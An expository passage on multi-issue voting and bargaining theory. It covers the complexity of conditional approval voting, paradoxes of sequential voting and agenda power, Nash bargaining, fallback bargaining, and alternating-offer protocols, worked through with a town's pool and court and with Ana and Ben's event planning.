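The rule also works well in the town. The 100 voters who want exactly one project can approve the pool only if there is no court, and the court only if there is no pool. Building both projects then causes 200 dissatisfactions, while building either project alone causes one. The pool and the court tie because an approval ballot does not record that 51 of the 101 voters prefer the court.

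Finding the winner is NP-hard even when all issues are yes/no questions and each voter declares just one dependency. Markakis and Papasotiropoulos identify when it becomes feasible, assuming that each issue depends on at most one other for any given voter. They combine all the voters' dependencies in one graph and consider its *treewidth*, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the winner can be found quickly for a class of elections exactly when the treewidth stays below some fixed limit. For example, if one central issue influences all the others, the graph is a star and its treewidth is 1.

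An organizer cannot easily enforce such a limit. *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* gives an example with only two voters. If the issues are arranged in a square, one voter can link them along the rows and the other along the columns. Each voter's pattern of dependencies is very simple, but the two patterns combined form a grid, whose treewidth grows with the number of issues.

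The same 2024 paper shows that no general method can do much better than trying every package if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of satisfying logical formulas. With *m* issues of *d* values each, there are *d*ᵐ packages, and under this hypothesis no general method reduces the exponent *m* by even a fixed small percentage. That proof uses complicated ballots, so the paper adds results for simpler ones, based on a weaker and more widely accepted conjecture. When an issue can depend on two others, the exponent still has to grow in proportion to *m*. When it can depend on only one, the exponent has to grow at least about as fast as *m*/log *m*. These limits hardly matter for ten yes/no issues, since a computer can check 1,024 packages quickly, but forty issues make about a trillion packages.

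Two restrictions on ballots make the count fast. The first applies to yes/no issues and lets voters link them only in the same direction. A voter may approve a park if there is a footpath, and no park if there is no footpath, but she may not approve a park on condition that there is no footpath. This suits projects that complement each other, but it excludes the ballots that helped the town, where the pool and the court are substitutes. The second lets each issue depend on at most one other and requires each of a voter's dependencies to involve at least one of a few key issues. It guarantees a fast count only if the number of voters, or of different dependency patterns among them, is also limited.

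An approximate winner is not always easier to find than an exact one. Markakis and Papasotiropoulos give a fast method that keeps total dissatisfaction within about 10.4% of the minimum when issues are yes/no, each issue depends on at most one other, and there is a further restriction on how many values a voter approves. Without additional restrictions, no fast method can guarantee a total within any fixed multiple of the minimum, unless P = NP. When the minimum is zero, any multiple of it is also zero, so such a method could be used to determine whether all the voters can be fully satisfied, which is itself NP-hard.

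### Settling the issues one at a time

Voting in sequence needs no special ballots. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, define it as follows:

1. Fix an order of the issues and choose a voting rule for each one (a *local rule*).
2. Ask every voter to rank the values of the first issue, apply its local rule and announce the result.
3. Do the same for the next issue, with voters answering in light of the results so far, until every issue has a value.

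Suppose Ana and Ben choose the venue first and then the month. Ben wins ties on the venue, and Ana wins ties on the month. They pick venue X. Ana now knows the venue and can ask for month 2, her favorite at X, so they end up with X2. With the same tie-breaking, separate votes gave them X3, which both like less.

If they had started with the month, Ana would not have known how to vote, because she wants month 3 at Y and month 2 at X. Lang and Xia therefore require an order in which each voter's preferences on an issue may depend on earlier issues but not on later ones. Ana's preferences meet this condition if the venue comes first, and Ben's meet it in either order because they are separable.

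The condition is weaker than separability. With two yes/no issues, there are 24 possible rankings of the four packages, of which eight are separable and twelve meet the condition for a given voting order. But the same order has to suit every voter. If one person's choice of month depends on the venue and another's choice of venue depends on the month, no order is safe for both. The town has no safe order either, since 100 of its voters want each project only if the other fails.

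When the condition holds, some good properties of the local rules carry over to the whole procedure. For instance, if every local rule treats all voters alike, so does the sequence. *Consistency* also carries over. It requires that if two groups choose the same package separately, they also choose it when they vote together. The two groups agree on the first issue, so a consistent local rule gives the same value for the combined group. The combined group then votes on the second issue given the same first value as each group had separately, and the same reasoning applies to each later issue.

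*Monotonicity* means that a winner cannot lose because a voter moves it up her list. When voting in sequence, whether this holds depends only on the last local rule. A voter's preference on an earlier issue must hold for several combinations of the later ones, so moving a single package cannot reverse that preference without violating this requirement.

A sequential rule can fail Pareto efficiency even if the rule used for each issue satisfies it. Letting Ben choose the venue and letting Ana choose the month are each efficient ways to decide that issue, but together they produced X2, and both Ben and Ana prefer Y1. Voting in sequence also doesn't change the outcome when voters are honest and have separable preferences, so the three voters who got 110 when they all preferred 001 would get 110 again. According to Brandt and colleagues' handbook, the only efficient sequential rules are dictatorships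 and the useless rule that declares all packages tied, except when there are just two yes/no issues, where sequential majority voting is efficient.

### Honest and strategic voters

If the condition is met, voters can answer each question honestly, but they may not want to. Lang and Xia's later work with Conitzer gives an example in which three residents vote first on a pool and then on a tennis court. Each outcome is written as two digits, the first for the pool and the second for the court, with 1 for yes.

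| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 01, 10, 00 |
| 2 | 10, 11, 01, 00 |
| 3 | 01, 00, 10, 11 |

If all three vote honestly, the pool passes with the votes of voters 1 and 2. Given the pool, voters 2 and 3 reject the court, and the outcome is 10.

Now suppose that they know each other's rankings and think ahead. They can work backward from the vote on the court:

- If the pool passes, voters 2 and 3 will reject the court, and the outcome will be 10.
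- If the pool fails, all three will vote for the court, and the outcome will be 01.

The vote on the pool is therefore a choice between 10 and 01. Voters 1 and 3 prefer 01, so they vote against the pool and the outcome is 01. Voter 1 does better by voting against the pool, even though she wants it whether or not there is a court.

If the others vote honestly and a tie defeats the pool, she would even do better by staying at home than by voting honestly. Voters 2 and 3 would split on the pool and then agree on the court, which gives 01. Under majority rule, a voter never does worse by turning up and voting honestly on a single yes/no question, but she can when several questions are voted on in sequence.

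Neither outcome is clearly better. Different majorities prefer 01 to 10, 10 to 11, and 11 to 01, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Borda count slightly favors the strategic result, giving 01 six points and 10 and 11 five each.

### The order as a source of power

Strategic voters would reach a different outcome if they voted on the court first. Voters 1 and 2 would then approve the pool whether the court passed, giving 11, or failed, giving 10. Voters 2 and 3 prefer 10 to 11, so they would reject the court, and the group would get 10 instead of 01. A chair who prefers the pool can get it by putting the court first on the agenda.

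The chair has the same power in the town of 101 voters if the voters are optimistic and don't plan ahead. If the town votes on the pool first, the pool passes 51 to 50 and the court then fails 100 to 1. If it votes on the court first, it builds only the court. Either result is much better than building both, but voting on the pool first prevents the town from choosing the Condorcet winner, which is the court alone.

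The handbook describes a proposal by Airiau and colleagues to let voters help choose the agenda. Each voter reports which issues depend on which others, and a rule combines the reports into an order without circular dependencies. The handbook also notes that under reasonable assumptions about how people vote, most problems of manipulating the agenda are NP-hard. That hardness gives little protection when there are few issues, because five issues have only 120 possible orders and a chair with good information could check them all.

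Optimism can lead to worse results with three issues. Lang and Xia give an example with 101 voters. Fifty rank 110 first and 111 last. Another fifty rank 101 first and 111 second to last. The last voter ranks 011 first and prefers all four packages with no on the first issue to any package with yes. The first hundred vote yes on the first issue in the hope of getting their favorites. The second and third issues then each pass by 51 to 50, which makes the outcome 111. Every voter prefers any of the four packages with no on the first issue to this outcome.

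This is consistent with Lacy and Niou's finding that voting in sequence on yes/no issues never elects a package that loses to all others. The last vote directly compares two complete packages, so the winner must beat at least one other. In this example, 111 beats only 110. The guarantee of one victory becomes weaker as the number of packages grows.

### When everyone thinks ahead

Perhaps voters who know each other's preferences and plan ahead would avoid such disasters. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, prove that they may not. They study majority votes on *p* yes/no issues when every voter knows the order and everyone's full ranking, and reasons backward as the three residents did. With at least 2*p*² + 1 voters, there are preferences for which

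- every voter ranks the winner among her last ⌊*p*/2 + 2⌋ packages, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and
- 2ᵖ − *p*(*p* + 1)/2 packages Pareto-dominate the winner.

For ten issues, this takes at least 201 voters. Every voter ranks the winner among the last seven of the 1,024 packages, and all of them prefer the same 969 packages (1,024 − 55) to it.

At least with an odd number of voters, the most satisfied voter can rank the winner as low as seventh from the bottom, but no lower. At each of the ten stages, more than half the voters prefer the winner to the package that the group would have reached by deciding that issue the other way. These ten packages are all different, so on average a voter prefers the winner to more than five of them, and at least one voter must prefer it to six or more. The majority votes guarantee nothing about the other 1,013 packages, because the group never compares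 them with the winner.

Changing the order in which issues are voted on does not reliably solve the problem. Xia and colleagues construct preferences for which the winner ranks near the bottom of every voter's list, whatever the order. Similar failures occur even when preferences meet Lang and Xia's condition, but some cannot occur when preferences are separable, or when they are lexicographic, meaning that a more important issue outweighs all the less important ones.

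These results show what can happen but not how often it does. The assumptions are also extreme, since each of 201 people would have to know how the other 200 rank 1,024 packages.

Voting in sequence has limits even when everyone votes honestly. In *Paradoxes of multiple elections*, Conitzer and Xia (2012) compare the sequential winner with the winners under common rules that score whole packages. They consider yes/no issues and preferences that are separable or lexicographic, or that at least meet Lang and Xia's condition. For many of the common rules, the sequential winner is not even a good approximation of the rule's own winner, so a group that wants something like the Borda winner cannot count on getting it by voting in sequence.

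Sequential voting does save effort, because it collects preferences as it decides, while the other methods in this section collect all the ballots before determining a winner. Once Ana and Ben have settled on venue X, nobody needs to know which month Ana would like at Y or Z. Negotiators also reveal their preferences gradually, as offers and refusals make them relevant, but they can usually reopen an earlier point. Each result in a sequential vote is final, so Ana and Ben cannot switch from X2 to Y1 even though they both prefer it.

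## What bargaining adds to a voting rule

In a negotiation, either Ana or Ben could propose switching from X2 to Y1, and the other would accept. The oldest part of bargaining theory studies bargaining solutions, which leave out such offers and are easy to compare with voting rules.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can cooperate in more than one way and who know each other's preferences. He describes each possible agreement by its utilities to the first and second person, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the disagreement outcome by the corresponding utilities *d*₁ and *d*₂. They may also agree on a lottery, such as a coin toss between two packages.

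Preferences over lotteries give the numbers their meaning. If Ana is indifferent between Y2 and a coin toss between Y3 and Y1, then Y2 lies halfway between Y3 and Y1 on her scale. The scale's zero and unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperatures.

Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

among the agreements that leave neither person worse off than disagreement. It is the only solution that meets four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states in modern form:

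- *Pareto optimality*: no other possible agreement Pareto-dominates the chosen one.
- *Symmetry*: if exchanging the two people's utilities leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same utility.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of one person's scale does not change the agreement.
- *Contraction independence*: if some agreements become impossible but the chosen one does not, it remains the choice.

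To prove this, we set both disagreement utilities to zero and choose units so that the agreement with the largest product of utilities is worth 1 to each person. No agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small chance and otherwise led to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. We then enlarge the set of agreements to a symmetric one in which the utilities still add up to at most 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the solution of the larger set must be (1, 1). By contraction independence, (1, 1) is also the solution of the original set.

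We can try this on the venue example by using the Borda points as utilities. They are a poor substitute for real utilities, but they show how the calculation works.

| Outcome | Utility to Ana | Utility to Ben | Product if disagreement is worth 0 to both | Product if it is worth 6 to Ana and 0 to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| X2 | 5 | 5 | 25 | Ana refuses |
| X1 | 3 | 8 | 24 | Ana refuses |
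| Y2 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| Y3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If disagreement is worth nothing to either of them, Nash's solution is Y1, which is also the Borda winner. If Ana could organize an event of her own that she would like exactly as much as Y1, disagreement would be worth 6 to her. She would refuse X1 and X2 and gain nothing from Y1. Nash's solution would become Y2, with a product of 1 × 3 = 3, so Ana would get a later month although neither person's ranking of the nine packages has changed. The Borda winner would still be Y1 because the Borda count doesn't use disagreement values. Lotteries make no difference here. A coin toss between Y1 and Y3, for example, is worth 7 to Ana and 3 to Ben, just like Y2.

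Nash's example also has a combinatorial domain. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and can distribute them in 2⁹ = 512 ways. If they don't agree, each keeps what he has. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so including it in the trade lowers their total gain from 18 to 17. But it raises the product of their gains from 14 × 4 = 56 to 12 × 5 = 60.

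The total gain depends on arbitrary units. If we tripled all of Jack's numbers, which would not change his preferences, including the ball would raise the total from 26 to 27. The product of the gains is higher with the ball included, whether or not we triple his numbers.

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with a condition about what happens when more agreements become possible. Their solution gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could hope for. When disagreement is worth 6 to Ana, she can hope to gain at most 2 (from Y3) and Ben at most 6 (from Y1). Y2 gives each of them exactly half, so both solutions select Y2 here, though they often differ in other cases.

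### Why Nash needs more than rankings

Kıbrıs illustrates the role of utilities with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff the country will charge on imports from the EU. The tariff *t* can be anything from 0 to 1, and disagreement is worth 0 to both sides. If the EU's utility is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, the product of the two utilities is largest at a tariff of 1/2. If the country's utility is √*t* instead, it still prefers higher tariffs but is more averse to risk. The product is then largest at 1/3, so the country gets a worse deal even though both sides rank the tariffs as before.

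Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, published in 1969, concluded that a different solution could not work with rankings alone in a setting like Nash's. For two parties, the only solutions that depend only on the order of each side's utilities are to give one party everything or to choose disagreement.

If a solution to the tariff negotiation is based on rankings, it must pick the same tariff after we renumber the utilities without changing their order. The country's utility is initially *t* and the EU's is 1 − *t*, so they always add up to 1. We can replace each of the country's utilities *u* by √*u*, and each of the EU's by 1 − √(1 − *u*). Both changes preserve the order, and the new utilities also add up to 1 at every tariff. The possible pairs of utilities are therefore the same as before, so the solution must pick the same pair.

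Suppose this pair is (0.5, 0.5). Under the original numbering it means a tariff of 50%. Under the new numbering the country's utility is √*t*, which equals 0.5 at a tariff of 25%, so the same preferences lead to two different tariffs. The only pairs that avoid this contradiction are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are the two one-sided deals and disagreement.

Shapley saw this as realistic, because bargaining tests how badly people want things as well as what they want. But the argument also assumes that a solution uses only pairs of utilities, not the physical description of the agreements. A rule such as "always set the tariff at 50%" uses that description and so avoids the contradiction, though it ignores preferences. The argument also doesn't extend to larger groups. For three parties, Kıbrıs describes a solution that uses only rankings and favors no one.

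With two parties, a finite list of outcomes is enough to avoid this problem. Y1 is third of nine on Ana's list and stays third under any renumbering that keeps her order, so a rule can use the rankings themselves. A continuous range of tariffs has no third-best tariff for a rule to use.

*Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* (Kıbrıs and Sertel, 2007) shows that an infinite set of options causes trouble even when the options are discrete. If the options form a chain with no best or worst, and two parties rank them in opposite directions, then moving every option up one place in the chain leaves both rankings looking the same. A rule that ignores the options' names therefore has no basis for choosing one option over its neighbor, so it must choose infinitely many of them or none.

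### Fallback bargaining

Brams and Kilgour (2001), in *Fallback bargaining*, describe a procedure for choosing from a finite list of outcomes. Each party starts with its first choice. If these differ, every party adds its second choice, then its third, and so on until some outcome is acceptable to everyone.

| Step | Ana accepts | Ben accepts | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y3 | X1 | nothing |
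| 2 | Y3, Y2 | X1, Z1 | nothing |
| 3 | Y3, Y2, Y1 | X1, Z1, Y1 | Y1 |

Everyone has accepted an outcome once the party who ranks it lowest has reached it. Fallback bargaining therefore picks the outcome whose worst rank is best, which is also the aim of Li and Vo's search through partial packages. The result is always Pareto-optimal, because everyone would have accepted an outcome they all preferred at an earlier step. With two parties, the result is also around the middle of each party's ranking or higher. If there are nine outcomes, Ana and Ben must agree by the fifth step, because each then accepts five of the nine and at least one outcome must be on both lists.

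Fallback bargaining closely resembles a voting rule named after James W. Bucklin, variants of which a handful of US states used in the early twentieth century. Under Bucklin's rule, officials count the first choices, and if no candidate has a majority, they add the second choices and sometimes the third. *Compromise Rules Revisited* (Merlin, Özkal Sanver and Sanver, 2019) places both methods in a family of rules that differ only in the *quota*, the number of supporters an option needs. The count moves down the voters' rankings until some option meets the quota, and if several do, the one with the most supporters wins. Bucklin's rule requires a majority, and fallback bargaining requires everyone. A majority of two voters is both of them, so Ana and Ben would reach Y1 by either method.

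The quota matters a great deal in larger groups. In an example by Merlin and colleagues, ten voters rank four options:

- 4 voters: a, b, c, d
- 3 voters: b, c, d, a
- 2 voters: c, d, a, b
- 1 voter: d, a, b, c

| Quota | Where the count stops | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | first choices | a, with 4 supporters |
| 5 to 7 | second choices | b, with 7 supporters |
| 8 or 9 | third choices | c, with 9 supporters |
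| 10 | fourth choices | all four tie |

If every option is somebody's last choice, a group that insists on unanimity has to go to the bottom of its members' lists, where every option is acceptable and the procedure rules nothing out. This cannot happen when there are fewer voters than options, but larger groups may still have to go further down their lists. With nine options, two people always agree by fifth place, three by seventh and five by eighth, while nine people may have to go all the way to ninth.

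Fallback bargaining can still give a large electorate a clear answer if its preferences are similar enough. In the town of 101 voters, it selects the tennis court alone, which every voter ranks first or second and which is also the Condorcet winner. But if one new resident ranked the court last, the winner would be the pool alone, which nobody ranks below third. In a pairwise vote between the pool and the court, the newcomer would only produce a 51 to 51 tie. Under fallback bargaining, the court would still lose even if another thousand residents moved in who ranked it first and the pool second, because their votes would not improve its worst rank.

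*A characterization of the maximin rule in the context of voting* derives the rule from five conditions, one of which is called duplication. Under the rule, adding copies of existing voters never changes the result. That may be reasonable if each voter represents a party whose consent the group needs, but it is hard to defend in a referendum. Brams and Kilgour note that the rule can pass over the first choice of a majority. For example, if two voters rank a, b, c, d and a third ranks b, c, d, a, it selects b.

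Counting places also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the only options are Y2, which Ana prefers, and X1, which Ben prefers. The two tie. Now they add Z1, which both like less than X1. Ana ranks the options Y2, X1, Z1 and Ben ranks them X1, Z1, Y2, so X1 wins because it is in the top two of both lists. Ben could therefore gain by suggesting an option that has no chance of being chosen. With Nash's solution and fixed utilities, adding Z1 would not change which of the other two had the larger product.

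de Clippel and Eliaz (2009), in *Reason-Based Choice*, treat this effect as a point in the rule's favor, at least as a description of behavior. In experiments, people who are torn between two products often choose the one that is clearly better than some third product. De Clippel and Eliaz model such a person as two inner selves who reach a compromise by fallback bargaining.

### Fallback bargaining with a veto

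So far the parties could not walk away, but Brams and Kilgour also let each party rank "impasse" among the options and reject anything below it. If Ana places impasse just below Y2 and Ben places it just below Y1, she accepts only Y3 and Y2, and he accepts only X1, Z1 and Y1. They fail to agree because no option is acceptable to both.

Kıbrıs and Sertel make the rule depend on the disagreement outcome. Their *Unanimity Compromise* is fallback bargaining for two parties, and it may select an outcome that one of them likes less than disagreement. To prevent this, their *Rational Compromise* first removes every outcome that either party ranks below disagreement, then applies the same procedure to the shortened lists. The table shows the result for Ana and Ben, with "no event" as the disagreement outcome.

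| Position of "no event" | Unanimity Compromise | Rational Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Last for both | Y1 | Y1 |
| Just below Y1 for Ana, last for Ben | Y1 | Y2 |
| Last for Ana, just below X1 for Ben | Y1 | X1 |

The last row is simple. Ben prefers no event to anything except X1, so X1 is the only possible agreement.

The middle row is more surprising, because both Ana and Ben prefer Y1 to no event, so neither would veto it. But Ana would veto every package at venues X and Z. With those removed, her ranking is Y3, Y2, Y1 and Ben's is Y1, Y2, Y3, and they settle on Y2, the second choice of both. Y1 looked like a concession by Ben when X1 and Z1 ranked above it on his list, but after the removal it is his first choice.

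To imitate Nash's solution, Kıbrıs and Sertel also multiply each option's places in the two parties' shortened lists, counting from the bottom. With "no event" as 0, Y2 gets 2 × 2 = 4, while Y3 and Y1 get 3 × 1 = 3 each. This rule also selects Y2, but unlike Nash's solution, it violates contraction independence, as do all the other rules that Kıbrıs and Sertel compare except dictatorship.

### A common scale for two parties

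Fallback bargaining treats Ana's third choice as equivalent to Ben's. Some comparison of this kind is hard to avoid. Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, lists four conditions, one of them about sequences of bargaining problems, that together force a solution to equalize the two parties' gains on some scale. The parties then need to know which scale to use.

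In *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) propose a compromise rule that also works for infinitely many policies. They measure a policy's worth to a party by the share of all policies that the party ranks no higher than it. The rule selects the policy that makes the smaller of the two parties' shares as large as possible. With nine packages that count equally, Y1 is worth 7/9 to both Ana and Ben, and the rule gives the same result as fallback bargaining.

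Suppose instead that the policies are the numbers from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the first party's ideal policy is 0.1, and it dislikes deviations in either direction equally. The second party's ideal is 0.5, and it dislikes deviations below 0.5 twice as much as deviations above it. The first party prefers 30% of all policies to 0.3, the midpoint between the two ideals, while the second party prefers 60% of them to it. The compromise is 0.375, where both figures are 37.5%.

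Scales of this kind avoid Shapley's contradiction because they use the policies as well as the rankings. In the tariff negotiation, a tariff of *t* is at least as good as a share *t* of all tariffs in the country's ranking, and at least as good as a share 1 − *t* in the EU's. The compromise is a tariff of 50%, whatever either side's attitude to risk.

But someone has to decide how much weight each policy gets. Echenique and Núñez acknowledge that they have not solved the ethical problem of comparing people's utilities. They prove that a suitable choice of weights can make any Pareto-optimal policy the compromise, as long as it is neither party's favorite.

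The same problem arises in finite domains, where it depends on how the group divides up the issues. Suppose venue Y has ten free dates in month 2, and Ana and Ben list them as ten separate options. Y1 then falls to twelfth place on Ana's list, because she prefers Y3 and all ten dates to it. At least one of the ten dates is eleventh or better on both lists, however Ana and Ben order them. Fallback bargaining now selects a date in month 2, although Ana and Ben have only described the same possibilities in more detail.

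### An extra input or a different problem

Bargaining can look like social choice with a disagreement outcome added. Kıbrıs and Sertel's rule has this form, since it removes the options somebody would veto and then applies a voting rule. A group could do the same with the Borda count. Some bargaining rules don't use a disagreement outcome, including the utilitarian rule in Kıbrıs's survey, which maximizes the sum of utilities, and Echenique and Núñez's compromise.

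However, the veto arguably makes bargaining a different problem. Suppose "no event" is on the ballot, and Ana ranks it third, just above Y1, while Ben ranks it last. In a Borda count with ten options, Y1 wins with 13 points and "no event" gets 7, so Ana has to accept a package she likes less than having no event. In a negotiation she would refuse Y1, leaving only Y3 and Y2.

The two views fit different uses of a bargaining solution. Kıbrıs distinguishes between recommending an agreement, as an arbitrator would, and predicting what the parties will agree on, which was Nash's aim. An arbitrator whose decision is binding may use or ignore the disagreement outcome. A prediction has to account for it, because a party that can do better by walking away probably will.

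Treating bargaining as an extended voting rule therefore works well for calculating an agreement, but it doesn't explain why the parties would accept that agreement. Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018) write in *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* that such rules are useful only if the parties cooperate or a central authority can enforce the procedure. But they also find that two parties who know each other's rankings and take turns making offers can reach an outcome that the Rational Compromise would select.

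## Offers and counter-offers between two parties

A bargaining solution specifies an agreement, but Ana and Ben still have to reach it. They need a negotiation protocol, which determines the moves they can make, and each needs a *strategy* for choosing among those moves. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) compares the protocol to the rules of chess and the strategy to a player's way of choosing moves. Most results about protocols assume that the strategies are in equilibrium, so that neither party would gain by changing only its own strategy.

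### Conceding step by step

The *monotonic concession protocol* runs in rounds, and in each round both parties make a proposal at the same time.

1. In the first round, each may propose any package.
2. In later rounds, each either repeats her last proposal or *concedes*, which means proposing something the other party likes better.
3. They have an agreement when one party likes the other's proposal at least as much as her own. If this is true of both, a coin toss decides.
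4. If both repeat themselves in the same round, the talks fail and they get the disagreement outcome.

In 1930 the economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested a rule for who should concede. If disagreement is worth 0 to both, a party's willingness to risk failure is

(utility of own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) / utility of own proposal.

Each party's figure is what she would lose by accepting the other's offer, divided by what she would lose if the talks failed. The party with the lower figure concedes far enough that the other has to concede next. If the figures are equal, both concede.

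Suppose Ana and Ben use their Borda points as utilities. Ana opens with Y3 and Ben with X1.

| Ana proposes | Ben proposes | Ana's risk figure | Ben's risk figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y3 | X1 | 5/8 | 1 | Ana concedes |
| Y1 | X1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Ben concedes |
| Y1 | Y1 | | | Agreement |

Ana skips Y2 because it would leave her at 4/7 and Ben at 5/8, so she would have to concede again. Ben then looks for his favorite among the packages that Ana prefers to X1, and that is also Y1.

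The economist John Harsanyi later gave a reason for using this formula. In the first round, Ana can accept X1 and get 3 points for certain, or hold out for 8. If Ben refuses Y3 with probability *p*, holding out gives her 8(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 3 as long as *p* is below 5/8. Her risk figure is therefore the highest chance of refusal at which holding out is still as good as accepting X1. Ben would get nothing from Y3, so he loses nothing by holding out.

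Zeuthen's rule also leads to Nash's solution. As Endriss explains, a party has the lower figure exactly when her proposal has the lower product of utilities. The products here are 0 for Y3, 24 for X1 and 36 for Y1, so each concession leads to a proposal with a higher product. If disagreement is worth 6 to Ana, only Y3, Y2 and Y1 are acceptable to her. She opens with Y3 and Ben with Y1, each would gain nothing from the other's proposal, and both concede to Y2, which is again Nash's solution.

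The strategy is not quite an equilibrium, because a party can sometimes gain by standing still in the last round. Suppose two packages remain, one worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and the other worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Both risk figures are 1/2, so both concede under the strategy, and a coin toss gives each of them 1.5 on average. But if Ana expects Ben to concede, she can stand still and get 2. If both reason like this, the talks fail. In another pattern of play, which is an equilibrium, each concedes with probability 2/3, but the talks still fail one time in nine.

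A simpler protocol avoids this problem. Each party names one package, and the package with the higher product of utilities wins. Ana and Ben would both name Y1. Endriss still studies the concession protocol because it resembles how people negotiate. But Endriss notes that you need to know your opponent's utilities to concede, since otherwise you can't tell whether a new proposal is better for them.

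### The price of delay

A party that makes no concession in the concession protocol risks ending the talks immediately. Often, though, a refusal only delays agreement, and Rubinstein's 1982 model covers this case. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. The number of rounds is unlimited, but each round of delay multiplies the value of the pie by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

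Ana could threaten to refuse anything below 99% of the pie. Ben has no reason to believe her, because she would hurt herself by refusing a reasonable offer. Game theorists usually exclude such empty threats by looking for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each party's strategy is a best response to the other's from every point in the talks onward, including points the talks never reach.

Let *v* be the share that a proposer gets. If Ben refuses Ana's offer, he becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δ*v* to him now. Ana therefore has to offer him δ*v* and keeps 1 − δ*v*. This must equal *v*, so

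*v* = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, Ana gets about 53% and Ben accepts the remaining 47% immediately. With δ = 0.99, she gets 50.25%. As the loss from delay approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

The split also approaches Nash's solution when the two sides differ in their attitude to risk. In the earlier tariff negotiation, the EU's utility was 1 − *t* and the candidate country's was √*t*. If the country proposes first, the same reasoning gives a tariff of 1/(1 + δ + δ²), which approaches Nash's solution of 1/3 as δ approaches 1.

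A deadline can change the split a great deal. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, work backward from the last round, in which the proposer can take everything. If there are two rounds, Ben could take the whole pie in the second, when it has shrunk to δ, so Ana has to give him δ in the first. With more rounds, the same reasoning gives the first proposer a share of 1 − δ + δ² − …, with one term per round. With δ = 0.9, Ana gets 100% if there is one round, 10% if there are two and 91% if there are three. With ten rounds she gets 34%, because Ben would make the last offer. Her share settles near 53% only when the deadline is far away.

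### Vetoes on a finite list

Ana and Ben must choose from nine packages, whereas a pie can be divided in any proportion. In 1993, Anbarci proposed a protocol for finite lists called *voting by alternating offers and vetoes*. The parties take turns offering a package, which the other accepts or refuses. No package may be offered twice. If they refuse all the others, they must take the last one. The protocol needs only each party's ranking of the packages, and it assumes that both prefer any package to no agreement.

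With nine packages, each party can refuse four offers before only one package is left. Ana can therefore always avoid her four worst packages, which are X1, Z1, Z2 and Z3, and Ben can avoid his, which are Y2, X3, Z3 and Y3. This leaves Y1 and X2. Both parties prefer Y1 to X2, and Y1 is the equilibrium outcome.

Erlich and colleagues give strategies that lead there. When it is your turn, look for a package in the lower part of both rankings and offer that. If there is none, offer the package that the other party likes least. When you receive an offer, accept it only if it is at least as good for you as what you would get by refusing. If Ana starts, the offers are

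Z3, X3, Z2, Z1, Y3, X1, Y2, X2,

and each of them meets with a refusal, so Y1 remains. These offers look strange because an offer here is also a way to get rid of a package. If Ana opened with her favorite, Y3, Ben would refuse it and she could never propose it again.

The talks can also be much shorter if Ana opens with Y1. Ben accepts, because refusing would eventually lead to X2, which he likes less. The game has more than one equilibrium path, but they all end in the same outcome.

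Erlich and colleagues prove that this outcome is always one that fallback bargaining, which is equivalent to Bucklin's rule with two voters, would select. The first three offers in the example remove Z3, X3 and Z2, which are low on both lists. Six packages remain, and it is Ben's turn. Ana can still avoid her three worst (X2, X1 and Z1), and Ben can avoid his two worst (Y2 and Y3). These groups don't overlap, so only Y1 is left. Fallback bargaining also selects Y1, because it is the only package in the upper part of both lists.

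Two parties who know each other's rankings can thus carry out a voting rule without anyone collecting ballots or announcing a winner. Each does the calculation privately to decide what to offer and accept. Erlich and colleagues' method takes time proportional to the number of packages, while exploring every possible course of the talks would take exponential time. The method is fast for nine packages but slow when many issues make the number of packages very large.

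Bucklin's rule sometimes selects two packages, and then the outcome can depend on who starts. Suppose that only Y2 and X1 are available. If Ana starts, Ben can refuse Y2, which leaves X1, so he gets X1. If Ben starts, Ana can refuse X1 and get Y2. When Bucklin's rule selects only one package, as it does with the full list of nine, it makes no difference who starts.

As in fallback bargaining, Ben can gain if they add Z1 as a third package to these two. If he starts, he then gets X1 instead of Y2, because he could make sure they ended up with Z1 if Ana refused X1.

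Neither party can walk away under this protocol. Ana can refuse only four of the nine packages. If she would rather have no event than accept Y1, the parties first have to shorten the list, as the Rational Compromise does.

### Playing without knowing the other's ranking

Erlich and colleagues also study parties who know nothing about each other's rankings, not even which ones are likely. Ideally, each party would have a strategy based only on her own ranking that was a best response whatever the other's ranking was. Such a pair of strategies is called an *ex-post equilibrium*, and Erlich and colleagues prove that this protocol has none.

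In their proof, two parties rank six options, shown here as letters:

- First party: a, b, c, d, e, f
- Second party: c, d, b, a, e, f

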